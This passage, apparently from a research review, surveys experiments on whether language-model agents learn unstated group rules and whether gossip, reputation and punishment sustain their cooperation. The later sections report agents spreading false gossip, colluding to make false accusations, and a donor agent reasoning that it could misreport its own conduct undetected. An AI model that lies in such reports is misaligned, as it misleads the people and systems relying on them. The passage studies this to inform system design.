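Later researchers have used silly rules to test newer language models, as Li and colleagues do in the simulated communities of *NormGym*. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found that agents with several newer kinds of normative module copied a group's irrelevant habits along with its rule.

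### Harmful rules and willing punishers

A group that can enforce a pointless rule can also enforce a cruel one. Boyd and Richerson wrote in the title of their 1992 paper that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "or anything else". The simulations support this. Köster and colleagues' agents earned the same 15 points for enforcing the important taboo or the silly one, and could tell the two apart only by the important one's delayed effects. If the researchers had made the most nourishing berry taboo, the agents would have had the same reason to punish anyone who ate it.

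Vinitsky and colleagues accept the objection, saying that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms, and that real norms can keep an economy inefficient or discriminate against whole classes of people. They regard this as an advantage for social scientists, who want a model that can reproduce bad norms as well as good ones, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to release such agents. The researchers add that enforcing norms takes effort, and that some systems of agents may be better off without them.

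One possible answer is that people leave bad groups. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, silly rules help them leave sooner. But a group in that model is bad when it fails to enforce its rules, and the important rules always protect the victim. A group that reliably enforced a rule against some of its own members would not look bad to the others. Members in the model can also leave without losing anything, which is rarely true of people born into a caste or a village.

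In Hadfield and Weingast's boycott model, a buyer joins a boycott only if the guild's rulings agree with her own view often enough, so an institution that depends on voluntary punishers cannot treat them too badly. The simulations lack this check because the researchers built in the motive to punish.

| Study | Where the rule comes from | Why agents punish |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | A fixed set of rules that all members know | Some members always punish |
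| Köster and colleagues | The researchers choose the taboo berries | 15 points for each marked agent |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | The group's earlier punishments | A bonus for punishing what the group punishes |
| *Altared Environments* | The researchers choose the colour | 10 points for each correct punishment |
| Sarkar and colleagues | The chieftain whom the villagers follow | The villagers' program makes them criticise |

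None of these agents could decide that a rule had become too bad to be worth enforcing. Researchers could test this by making the reward for punishing depend on how well the rules serve the punisher, and then introducing a rule that harms some of the agents. If the boycott model is right, the group should abandon a rule that harms agents it needs as punishers, but it could keep one that harms only agents it can do without, like the peasant whose business the seller didn't need. Even if the test supported the model, it would therefore not show that such groups protect their weakest members. Developers who want that protection would have to add it another way, such as by training fixed limits into the agents.

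The simulations also make violations unusually easy to recognise. Everyone nearby can see a grey or marked agent, whereas two honest merchants can disagree about whether a delivery was late. These groups therefore don't need anyone to hear both sides of a dispute. The agents also don't keep reputations. In Köster and colleagues' game, the mark disappears once somebody punishes the agent, so nobody can later refuse to deal with the punished agent because of what it did.

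In these studies, the researchers built whatever institutions existed, and the agents only had to learn to use them. *SCARCE* (2026) looks for institutions that language-model agents create themselves during long coding projects, and excludes rules that the environment gives them. In one run, agents built on four of the eight models tested, including Opus 5 and Kimi K3, showed reciprocity in 13% to 21% of rounds. Agents built on a fifth model showed it in 4% of rounds, and those built on the other three showed none.

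## Can language models learn a group's unstated rules?

Language models learn many human customs from their training data. A model that waits its turn in a simulated shop may be repeating one of these customs, so its behavior shows little about how it would handle an unfamiliar one. Researchers therefore invent rules that could not have appeared in the training data. Silly rules work well for this because a model can't infer them from the task itself.

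### Fifty invented rules

Li and colleagues put a newcomer in a café drawn on a grid, with five to nine other agents. A language model controls the newcomer, and a simple planning program controls each of the others. Every agent wears an orange, green or blue shirt to show its social group. The newcomer has an easy task, such as going to the counter and then leaving by a door, but one hidden rule applies to everyone in the café.

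Any agent can break the rule, but it then loses 20 points, and a red cross visible to everyone appears beside it for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each of its two goals, so a single violation cancels the reward for the whole task.

The test has two stages:

1. The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At least one of the other agents doesn't know the rule and sometimes breaks it, so the newcomer can see both violations and compliance. At each step, the model writes down its best guess at the rule and how confident it is.
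2. The researchers freeze the last guess and start six fresh episodes, three in the café and three in another building, such as a bank or a library. They arrange each episode so that an agent taking the shortest route would break the rule. The newcomer succeeds only if it finishes the task without a single violation.

The instructions state that a social norm may apply and that a red cross marks a violation. Even so, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in only 55.3% of the café episodes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. Four small open models succeeded in at most 3.3%.

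| Kind of rule | Number of rules | Example | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom one, blue by the right | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% |

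The difficulty was in learning the rule. Opus 5 could do the task itself, scoring 95.7% when violations didn't count, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about nine times in ten when the researchers told it the rule. The models could mostly apply what they learned in new places, and Opus 5 still succeeded in 51.3% of episodes in the other buildings.

The differences between kinds of rule are less certain because each percentage in the table comes from only 11 to 16 separate attempts to learn a rule. All three café episodes for a rule depend on the same frozen guess, so they count as one attempt.

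The human score of 88% is based on the best result for each rule, not the average. Li and colleagues gave 50 people two rules each from a set of 25, so about four people tried each rule. If everyone had a 41% chance of mastering a rule, at least one of four people would master it about 88% of the time. The figure shows that people can learn most of these rules in the time allowed, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but it doesn't show that a typical person would beat Opus 5.

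Programs learned very little from penalties alone. The researchers also trained conventional reinforcement-learning programs from scratch, with a million steps of practice on each rule. These succeeded in 8.0% or 12.7% of café episodes, depending on the design. The same programs finished the task almost every time when there were no penalties, but with penalties they spent more than half their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing else. An agent that doesn't understand a rule can avoid breaking it by standing still, so the researchers count an episode as a success only if the newcomer also finishes its task.

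### Whose mistakes the models learn from

A newcomer can learn an unstated rule from its own violations, others' violations, and what others do without anyone objecting. To find out which of these the models used, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score every written guess from 1 to 7 for how closely it matched the true rule. Thirty people checked 300 of these scores and agreed with about 70% of them.

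The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after another agent's violation, and hardly at all after other agents complied. Among the stronger models, most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps. After that, the quality of the guesses barely changed, although the newcomers kept breaking the rule and losing points for it.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. It kept this belief from step 40 to step 96, even though other agents made 173 such moves in that time and never received a red cross for any of them. The model gave up the belief only when it was penalised for a move of its own.

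Those 173 moves were strong evidence. The model's notes covered only the last ten steps, but ten steps would have contained about 30 of the moves. Even if the group punished only one violation in five, the chance of 30 in a row going unpunished would be about one in 800.

The design of the test may have made the models look worse at learning from others than they are. In the prompts that Li and colleagues published, the newcomer is notified in writing when it has been penalised, and its notes keep up to five of its older penalties. Another agent's penalty appears only as a red cross in the picture for that step, and stays in the notes only if the model mentioned it in its reasoning. The models could therefore have failed to learn from others partly because they didn't spot a small cross or remember it later. The human participants used the same interface but could rely on their own memories,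 and they reported learning either mainly from watching others or equally from watching others and from their own mistakes.

When an agent learns mainly from its own violations, other people bear the consequences. At the care home described earlier, an employee who learned this way would have to leave a colleague to lift a resident alone before she understood that this was wrong. She would also learn little from seeing colleagues enforce the snack queue, even though newcomers are supposed to learn from watching people enforce silly rules.

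Li and colleagues tried to train a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to work out a group's unstated rules. They used 33 of the rules for training and kept 17 for testing. They trained a separate version of the model for each kind of rule, so a version trained on some queue shapes was tested on others. Before training, the model never succeeded on the 17 test rules. The most effective training combined choosing permitted moves with judging whether another agent's move broke the rule, and it raised success to 13.7% (seven of 51 episodes).

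The model had learned the exercises much better than this result suggests. Training only on judging raised its accuracy on new examples from 53.4%, close to chance, to 79.9%, but it still never succeeded in the full test. After every kind of training, the model's guesses barely changed when it watched other agents. The model is small, so these results may not show what training could do for a larger one.

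### Familiar customs in group chats

Strong models seem to learn a custom from other people's behaviour when it is one they could already know. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested six models in simulated group chats. In one type of chat, students discuss their exam results and the unstated custom is to answer bad news with a dark joke, so a newcomer who offers sympathy breaks it. Some chats have opposite customs, such as answering useful messages with an emoji in one group and with a written reply in another, so a model can't do well in all of them by always being polite.

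Each model was the newcomer in 1,000 group chats of up to eight turns. The other three or four members were also language models, instructed to follow the custom and to react when the newcomer broke it. The researchers counted the examples of the custom the newcomer saw before its first mistake, then measured what share of its later actions broke the custom. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to break the custom less often after their first mistake when they had seen more examples before it (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The researchers found no measurable relationship for the four open-weight models.

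Learning is probably part of the explanation for this pattern. A model could also make its first mistake late, after many examples, and few mistakes afterwards because a custom happens to suit it, but we would then expect the open-weight models to show the same pattern.

The result is compatible with the 173 ignored moves. A few examples may be enough for a model to recognise which of many familiar styles a group chat is using, but in the café it has to construct a rule it has not encountered before. Models also found even familiar customs hard to follow when these went against their usual manner. Across the six models, compliance was 99.3% when the group preferred informal address and 64.3% when it preferred formal.

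Jacniacki and Bilski counted a repair whenever the newcomer apologised, took back what it had said or changed its style within three turns of a sanction. Across all six models, repairs followed 80.4% of direct complaints but only 61.4% of mocking imitations. Opus 4.7 repaired most often, at 84.3%, and the lowest rate was 57.6%. Some of these repairs may mean little, since a model can apologise without knowing what it did wrong.

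### A community that punishes with silence

Groups can also show disapproval by ignoring someone, which gives the person even less information than mockery does. Wynn and colleagues built a community that uses only this sanction. A newcomer (Gemma 3 4B, a small model) and two neighbours (GPT-5 nano) answer difficult multiple-choice questions and discuss each one over several rounds. Reading the neighbours' reasoning makes the newcomer more accurate, but they share it only if the newcomer's last message followed a hidden rule. Otherwise they reply "No response."

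The 48 rules are about how to write. One requires a star symbol, another requires exactly three paragraphs, and another replaces "a" with the made-up word "velmish". Over 50 questions, the newcomer starts by watching the neighbours talk to each other and gradually has to join in.

Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer only a memory of its last ten discussions. The newcomer rarely followed the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, did not solve the problem. They then tried four designs of a normative module, which in this study rewrites the newcomer's draft before the neighbours see it.

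| Module | What it does with the newcomer's draft |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Edits it to match the neighbours' past messages, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Summarises the neighbours' rule in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to follow it |
| Contrastive | Compares the neighbours' messages with newcomer messages that met with silence, states a rule that explains the difference, then edits |
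| Theory of mind | Estimates what each neighbour thinks the rule is and how strongly it enforces it, combines the estimates into one rule, then edits |

The modules ran on GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or the larger Gemma 4 31B. They made the newcomer follow the rules far more often, but the gains varied widely. Direct Edit had the highest average, at 61.4%. Infer + Edit reached 63.3% with Gemma 4 31B but only 5.9% with Qwen3 8B, because a wrong summary of the rule spoils every edit that follows.

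More elaborate reasoning about the neighbours' minds added little. In a smaller test on six rules with Qwen3 8B, the theory of mind module followed the rule 20.0% of the time. When Wynn and colleagues had it also estimate what each neighbour thought about the newcomer, the figure rose to 21.1%, but each update took 40% more calls to the model. The module received the neighbours' replies without names, so it had little way to tell what each of them believed.

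Some of the low scores reflect trouble carrying out a rule rather than learning it. The newcomer followed rules that required one small addition, such as a symbol, 60.8% of the time, but rules that required an exact count only 17.2% of the time. A model may know that the word "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with the made-up word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time, although the two rules are equally hard to understand. Li and colleagues could separate learning a rule from carrying it out because they also tested a model that already knew the rule.

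Wynn and colleagues conclude that a model needs some kind of normative module to learn such rules, but their comparison doesn't quite establish this. The newcomer's own instructions never mention a hidden rule. They tell it to find "constructive ways" to restart the discussion if the others won't engage, which would lead a sensible agent to try being friendlier. By contrast, three of the modules are instructed to look for the group's rule, and Direct Edit is instructed to match the group's style. The improvement may come partly from knowing that there is something to look for. Telling the memory-only newcomer that a rule existed would have shown how much. GPT-4 had a similar difficulty in Skymeadow until a module drew its attention to the villagers' criticism.

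### Copying habits along with the rule

Members of a real group also do many things that nobody enforces. Wynn and colleagues gave individual neighbours unenforced habits, such as adding a star or using a particular word, and counted how often the newcomer copied them. Copying was common, and newcomers that followed the true rule more often also copied more habits. Many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. The contrastive and theory of mind modules, which use information about sanctions, reduced the copying somewhat.

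The written rules show how the modules went wrong. In one community, the only real requirement was a lightning symbol. The theory of mind module's rule included the symbol but added a star and the words "side" and "velmish". The rule also gave these additions made-up purposes, such as using the star to mark secondary points in lists.

Wynn and colleagues then limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the neighbours long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or a timeline of at least six dated events, so that copying the habits left less room for the answer. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit. An agent that could distinguish the habits from the rule should have dropped the sonnet and kept the symbol, but accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, both fell by more than half.

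The researchers infer from these falls that the newcomers went on copying and ran out of words. That is plausible, but the newcomers may instead have missed the symbol, since a single symbol is harder to notice when every message contains a sonnet. A newcomer that missed it would break the rule and lose access to the neighbours' reasoning even if it copied nothing.

Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents a pointless habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the rule. It did worse on the other two, both of which forbade using a particular door. In one of these cases, it interpreted the pauses as a sign that agents were queueing and giving way to one another.

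| | Café test | Debate test |
|---|---|---|
| Models that had to infer the rule | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 31B |
| Rules | Eight that the model had already mastered | Writing rules from the list of 48 |
| Who has the habit | All the other agents | Individual neighbours |
| Sanction | A red cross as soon as the agent breaks the rule | Silence after a whole message |
| What the researchers count against the newcomer | Breaking the rule or not finishing the task | Copying any habit |

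The two results conflict much less than they appear to, mainly because the researchers counted different things. A newcomer in the café could pause after every move like everyone else and still succeed, as long as it followed the real rule. The café result therefore shows that a habit seldom made GPT-5.6 Sol forget or misread the rule, but the model may still have copied the habit.

Models in the café also inferred rules that didn't exist, even when nobody had planted a habit. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final guesses, 43% were false. It once described a queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of. At worst, an imaginary no-go area makes the newcomer take a detour, so Opus 5 could get the best score while guessing many false rules.

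The choice of rules also favoured the café model, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already learned all eight without any distraction. A habit is more likely to mislead a newcomer that is still unsure, but the researchers did not test the rules the model had found hard.

The sanctions also differ in how much a newcomer can learn from them. A red cross appears right after one move, so it has few possible causes. Silence follows a whole message, and almost anything in it could have been the cause. Suppose the rule requires a lightning symbol and one neighbour also likes to add a star.

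| Newcomer's message | Neighbours' reaction |
|---|---|
| No lightning, no star | Silence |
| Star only | Silence |
| Lightning and star | They share their reasoning |
| Lightning only | They share their reasoning |

Only the last message shows that the star is unnecessary. A newcomer that already gets answers by using both symbols has little reason to try leaving out the star, because including it is harmless and omitting it might stop the answers. As long as the habits do no harm, copying everything is a reasonable way to get answers. Direct Edit is also instructed to match the neighbours' messages, so its copying isn't evidence that the underlying model can't distinguish a habit from a rule.

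Still, the newcomer could have worked this out without risk. If one neighbour uses the star, the other doesn't, and they keep talking to each other, the star can't be compulsory. The modules mostly failed to draw this conclusion, much as GPT-5.6 Sol failed to learn from the 173 moves that nobody punished. Testing the same model in both settings would show how much of the remaining difference comes from GPT-5.6 Sol being more capable.

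### What children copy

Wynn and colleagues contrast the models with children, who also copy needless actions, a tendency psychologists call *over-imitation*. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe the usual experiment. A child watches someone get a reward by performing two actions, only one of which is necessary. Most children then perform both. When a puppet takes a turn and leaves out the needless action, children often criticise it without being asked. They seem to treat the whole sequence as a rule for everyone, which they enforce as well as follow.

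Children are also selective. Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Stefanie Keupp and others in which preschoolers copied needless actions less when copying had a material cost. Evans et al. (2018) varied how many demonstrators performed a needless action in front of children aged four to six. The children adjusted how far they followed the majority, and did not copy majorities that performed the needless action.

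But the contrast with models is less sharp than these studies suggest. Zhao (2023) found that when an adult presented building a tower as the goal, children faithfully copied the demonstrated steps even at a significant material loss. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* describes earlier research in which children performed redundant actions despite instructions and incentives not to. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy needless actions more faithfully than preschoolers do. People evidently copy at a loss too, and whether they stop depends on what they think the activity is for.

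Psychologists also disagree about why children copy. Wynn and colleagues favour the view that children infer a norm, while others think children copy any deliberate action first and consider its purpose later. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested 89 preschoolers who had seen one person behave helpfully and another behave badly. The children imitated both equally at first, and preferred the helpful person only once they knew there was more than one way to do the task. This suggests that copying comes first and that social judgement can correct it later. If so, children may start out much like the newcomers in the debate, and the difference is that the models lack this later correction.

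Neither test of language models has a counterpart to the puppet's turn. Researchers could add one by showing the newcomer a message with the lightning symbol but no star, and asking whether the group would object. A newcomer that had only copied the star might say no, while one that had mistaken the star for a rule would say yes and, if it could punish, might start enforcing a rule the group doesn't have.

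### What fixed rules and scripted neighbours leave untested

The rule stays the same during each run in both studies, so neither shows whether a model would detect a change. The café results give some reason to doubt that it would. A model that stops improving its guess after 50 steps and responds little to what others do could keep following an old rule long after everyone else had dropped it.

Enforcement is also unrealistically reliable. In the café, the simulation itself issues the red crosses, immediately and without mistakes, so the newcomer never has to work out who enforces the rule, who ignores violations, or whether a punisher has accused the wrong agent. The neighbours in the debate impose the sanction themselves, but they always agree. Neither test includes rival authorities like the chieftains of Skymeadow, or a dispute that somebody has to settle.

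The newcomers have no lasting reputation either. In the debate, one correct message restores access to the neighbours' reasoning, no matter how many violations came before it. A merchant with an unpaid judgment could not win back other traders' trust so easily. The newcomer in the café can only move or wait, whereas the care home employee could ask a colleague where the snack queue starts.

These scores come from particular models and may not hold for later ones. In the debate results, modules running on Gemma 4 31B followed the rule 68.5% of the time on average, about twice as often as those running on the two smaller models. But copying also rose, which suggests that rule-following and selectivity need not improve together. A more capable model could fit into more groups and still be unable to explain which of its habits the group requires.

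## Language-model agents that gossip and punish

A newcomer in the café or debate tests could break a rule without lasting harm to its reputation. Other researchers have tested whether records of one another's conduct, gossip, or the power to punish sustain cooperation among language-model agents, as they can among people. The results vary between models and sometimes change with a single sentence in the agents' instructions.

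### Accurate records over ten generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each round, a donor decides how much to give, and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so a donor benefits from giving only if later partners reward it.

The donor first sees a short record. If the recipient is Ana, the record might show that she gave Ben 60% of her units in the last round, that Ben gave Carla 50% in the round before, and what Carla gave before that. After 12 rounds the richer half of the agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continues for ten generations.

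All the agents in a group ran on the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative over the generations in three of five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents became only slightly more cooperative on average, and GPT-4o agents became less cooperative in every run. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs a minimum level of early generosity to become more cooperative, though five runs are too few to establish this.

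The agents partly tracked reputation and partly copied generosity. One Claude agent in the tenth generation gave 19% of its units plus a weighted average of the three donations on record, with most of the weight on the recipient's own. If everyone before had given 50%, this agent would give 69%, so its strategy pushes donations upwards. It gave only about a quarter of its units to a recipient who had given nothing. Like image scoring, the strategy penalises recipients for refusing to give even when they had good reason to refuse.

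When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record to the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. The longer record may have helped the agents judge one another, or it may only have shown them how generous the group was. Agents could not spread false gossip because the program supplied the records. As a next step, Vallinder and Hughes suggested letting recipients review donors.

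### A game in which recipients report on donors

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested such reviews. Hadfield is one of the co-authors. In their main experiment, nine agents each meet the other eight once, four times as donor and four times as recipient. Helping costs the donor 1 point and gives the recipient 5. Each meeting has three steps:

1. The donor reads a public log of earlier messages, consults its own memory, and helps or refuses.
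2. The recipient, who is the only witness, chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a public message of under 150 words.
3. Both agents write a short reflection on how to do better, which they keep in memory.

After one agent, Max, refused to help, the recipient wrote that his "repeated defection" undermined trust and deserved harsh criticism. Another recipient praised a donor named John and hoped he would set an example. Most models in this game praised donors who helped. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mostly criticised donors who refused, while ordinary chat models mainly described the refusal neutrally.

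Each agent's instructions are to maximise its own long-term reward. Agents alternate between the two roles, so a donor that helps gives up 1 point now to protect the 5 points it could receive at its next meeting. With a discount factor of δ, helping is worthwhile if 5δ is at least 1, meaning δ is at least 0.2. The main experiment used a δ of 0.99.

Without gossip, a selfish donor has no reason to help, because nobody else learns what the donor did. The same is true if everyone knows which round is the last. A good reputation is useless in that round, so every selfish donor refuses. That makes a good reputation useless in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. With gossip and no known last round, cooperation can be stable in theory, but so can a group in which everyone refuses.

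The table shows how often donors helped under four conditions, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, with a known last round | Gossip, with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What a selfish agent should do* | *Refuse* | *Help if others do* | *Refuse* | *Refuse* |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
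| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |

Gossip increased helping with every model. The game always stopped after 36 rounds, so the second and third columns differ only in the agents' instructions about its length. That difference alone moved o4-mini from almost always helping to almost never helping.

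GPT-4o Mini helped nearly every time there was gossip, whether or not helping could benefit it. DeepSeek-V3.1 gives the cleanest comparison because it ran with reasoning both on and off. When future rounds counted for almost nothing, it helped in 27% of rounds with reasoning off and never with reasoning on. Kimi K2, which Zhu and colleagues class as a reasoning model, fits this pattern less well. Results for Gemini and Qwen varied widely between runs, so their averages are imprecise.

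Results also varied with the game. When both partners had to choose at the same time, LLaMA agents with gossip cooperated only 17% of the time, while DeepSeek with reasoning still cooperated every time. In a simulated market where buyers posted reviews, DeepSeek's sellers supplied high-quality goods 99% of the time, up from 11% without reviews. Reviews did not raise GPT-4o Mini's average earnings.

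### Reputation or general generosity?

In a group where everyone helps, an agent that judges its partners behaves the same as one that helps everybody. Zhu and colleagues therefore added an agent that always refused to help and never sent messages. The others helped it less as reports of its refusals accumulated, so they were using its reputation, not just copying the generosity around them.

This test leaves out the harder case in which a cheat complains about being refused, as a real cheat would. Only recipients send messages, and this one was silent, so nobody criticised the donors who refused it. The strategy in Zhu and colleagues' proof does not deal with such complaints either, because it too treats every reported refusal alike. An agent could explain in words why a refusal was justified, which it could not do with a simple score, but the experiments don't isolate such cases.

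The agents also had help seeing that reputation mattered. Zhu and colleagues point out that the selfish objective does not tell agents to track reputation. But the rules state that future agents may act on past messages, and the recipient's instructions suggest using the log to judge whether the donor is trustworthy. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) makes the related point that cooperation in this experiment relies on social reasoning the models already had from their training. The experiment therefore shows that capable models can use gossip, but not whether agents could discover its value for themselves.

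Some models were very sensitive to other parts of the instructions. The main version explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Without that explanation, helping rose from 60% to 91% with Gemini and fell from 94% to 58% with LLaMA, while o4-mini and DeepSeek with reasoning always helped.

Agents also needed to agree on what a message meant. When recipients could send only an unexplained 1 or 0, o4-mini's rate of helping fell from 98% to 20%. One agent refused to help because, without a convention, a good signal wasn't worth earning. Once the instructions said that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, o4-mini helped 99% of the time. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's market needed a shared classification for the same reason.

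Zhu and colleagues conclude that such signals cannot fully replace gossip in words. This held for some models, such as Qwen, which helped 69% of the time with gossip and 36% with the explained signals. But four of the eight models did at least as well with the signals, so for them a shared meaning mattered more than rich language.

### When agents lie about one another

Some agents in this game gossiped falsely without being instructed to lie. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and a Qwen agent condemned a donor that had helped. In the theory, recipients gain nothing by lying or by telling the truth, because their earnings don't depend on what they report.

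Zhu and colleagues then added two colluding agents that always refused to help, praised each other and made false accusations against the other agents. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. No agent had met its current partner before, so it couldn't check that partner's reputation directly. But each agent knew what it had done, so one that was falsely accused had reason to distrust whatever else its accuser wrote.

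Letting donors report on themselves did more damage.

| Model | Helped, recipients' reports only | Helped, donors also report | Donors' reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |

LLaMA's figures are consistent with its donors claiming to have helped every time. A Qwen donor reasoned that in the first round, when no one had a track record, others would not know which of two conflicting reports to believe. Lying did not help the donors in the long run, because cooperation collapsed and everyone earned less. Zhu and colleagues describe the system as robust because most models still cooperated, but three of the eight did not.

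### Newer models and bare records

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games where players do better by being selfish unless something discourages it. Unlike the earlier groups, theirs mixed different models. They scored each group from 0 (everyone was selfish) to 1 (everyone cooperated).

| What the researchers added | Average score |
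|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 |
| A record of how the partner recently treated others | 0.32 |
| The same record, plus how those others had behaved | 0.23 |
| Repeated meetings with the same partner | 0.59 |

Reputation helped, but much less than meeting the same partner again. The models acted selfishly 80% to 100% of the time towards a partner that had just been selfish. But they did not reward good behaviour, and cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, which leaves little reason to earn a good reputation. Adding information about the partner's earlier partners made matters worse, whereas it had helped Vallinder and Hughes's Claude agents.

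Zhu and colleagues' agents may have done better because their log contained judgements as well as facts. An agent that reads "selfish" in a bare record has to decide whether the act was justified and whether others will agree. *SODE* (2026) fits this explanation. Its agents cooperated more with partners who had high public scores, and reasoning models distinguished more sharply between high and low scores than other models did. But the studies also differ in their games, models and instructions. A direct test would show the same agents a bare record, a score and a written judgement of the same conduct.

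### Paying to punish

Agents can also enforce cooperation by punishing one another directly. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts an experiment that had worked well with people. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents receive 20 tokens each, choose one of two groups, and decide how much to put into their group's pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and shares it equally among the group's members. If all seven join the same group, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes.

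In one of the groups, members then see what each person contributed and can spend tokens on sanctions. Each token either adds 1 to another member's earnings or takes away 3. Because punishers spend their own tokens, punishment creates the same second-order free-rider problem as among people.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of choices for the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
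| People in the original experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% |

The two models in the middle of the table almost always joined the group with sanctions, but contributed much less than people did. The reasoning model o1-mini mostly stayed out of that group and contributed little. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse, and GPT-4o hardly ever punished.

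The program reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so they could not recognise earlier free riders or track reputations. It also allowed no messages, which made false gossip impossible. Agents could respond to what each member had just contributed, but Llama's high contributions look more like general generosity than a response to anyone's record. Agents in the groups that grew more cooperative often said they made their choices to encourage cooperation.

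Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning may make models less cooperative. Zhu and colleagues disagree, because their strongest reasoning models always or nearly always helped when a good reputation was valuable. The two results are compatible, since the earlier game didn't reward a good reputation. In one explanation for contributing nothing, o1-mini wrote that its group had no way to enforce cooperation, but it could have joined the group that did. A selfish agent might stay out because it expects that nobody there will give up some of their own payoff to punish others, or to avoid being punished itself.

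The instructions differed too. Zhu and colleagues told their agents to be selfish, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal, so a model's trained habits could influence its behavior more. Those habits seem to have changed since then. In Tewolde and colleagues' games without any added mechanism, newer models acted selfishly whether or not they used reasoning, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

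Agents that can punish do not always use that power well. In a second version of their game, Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did so in 14% of meetings and ended up much poorer. Claude agents ended up richer, although they punished in only about one meeting in 1,700. The threat of punishment may explain this gain, but Claude's runs varied so much that it could also be chance.

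*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated a well-known experiment in which the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens. The same option slightly lowered contributions among language-model agents. The agents tended to punish those who gave more. People sometimes do this in revenge, but the agents' punishments were almost unrelated to the punishments they had received.

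*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes models trained on rewards for the whole group. Partway through training, a small version's contributions to a common pool collapsed and only partly recovered. When the game included a punishment stage, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout training.

Agents seem unlikely to propose peer punishment themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and wrote their own rules in 30 runs and never suggested that members should pay to punish one another. They proposed only penalties that the simulation or an overseer would impose. An automated search for effective rules did produce a rule requiring agents to punish their peers.

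## When agents misuse the reporting system

Users of online platforms can report violations, but the platform usually decides whether to fine or expel anyone. Reporting takes less effort than punishing, so more people should be willing to help enforce the rules. But a false report can also get a competitor punished. Reports can do more harm than gossip because they can get an agent removed from the platform. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied how language-model agents use such a system and how a platform can keep it working when some agents lie.

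### Three competitive settings

Ye and Steinhardt simulated two markets and a shared lake.

| Setting | What an agent does each round | What it earns | Where the rules come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Posts an advertisement for its product | A point for each of 64 simulated users who likes its post best | Meta's advertising policies |
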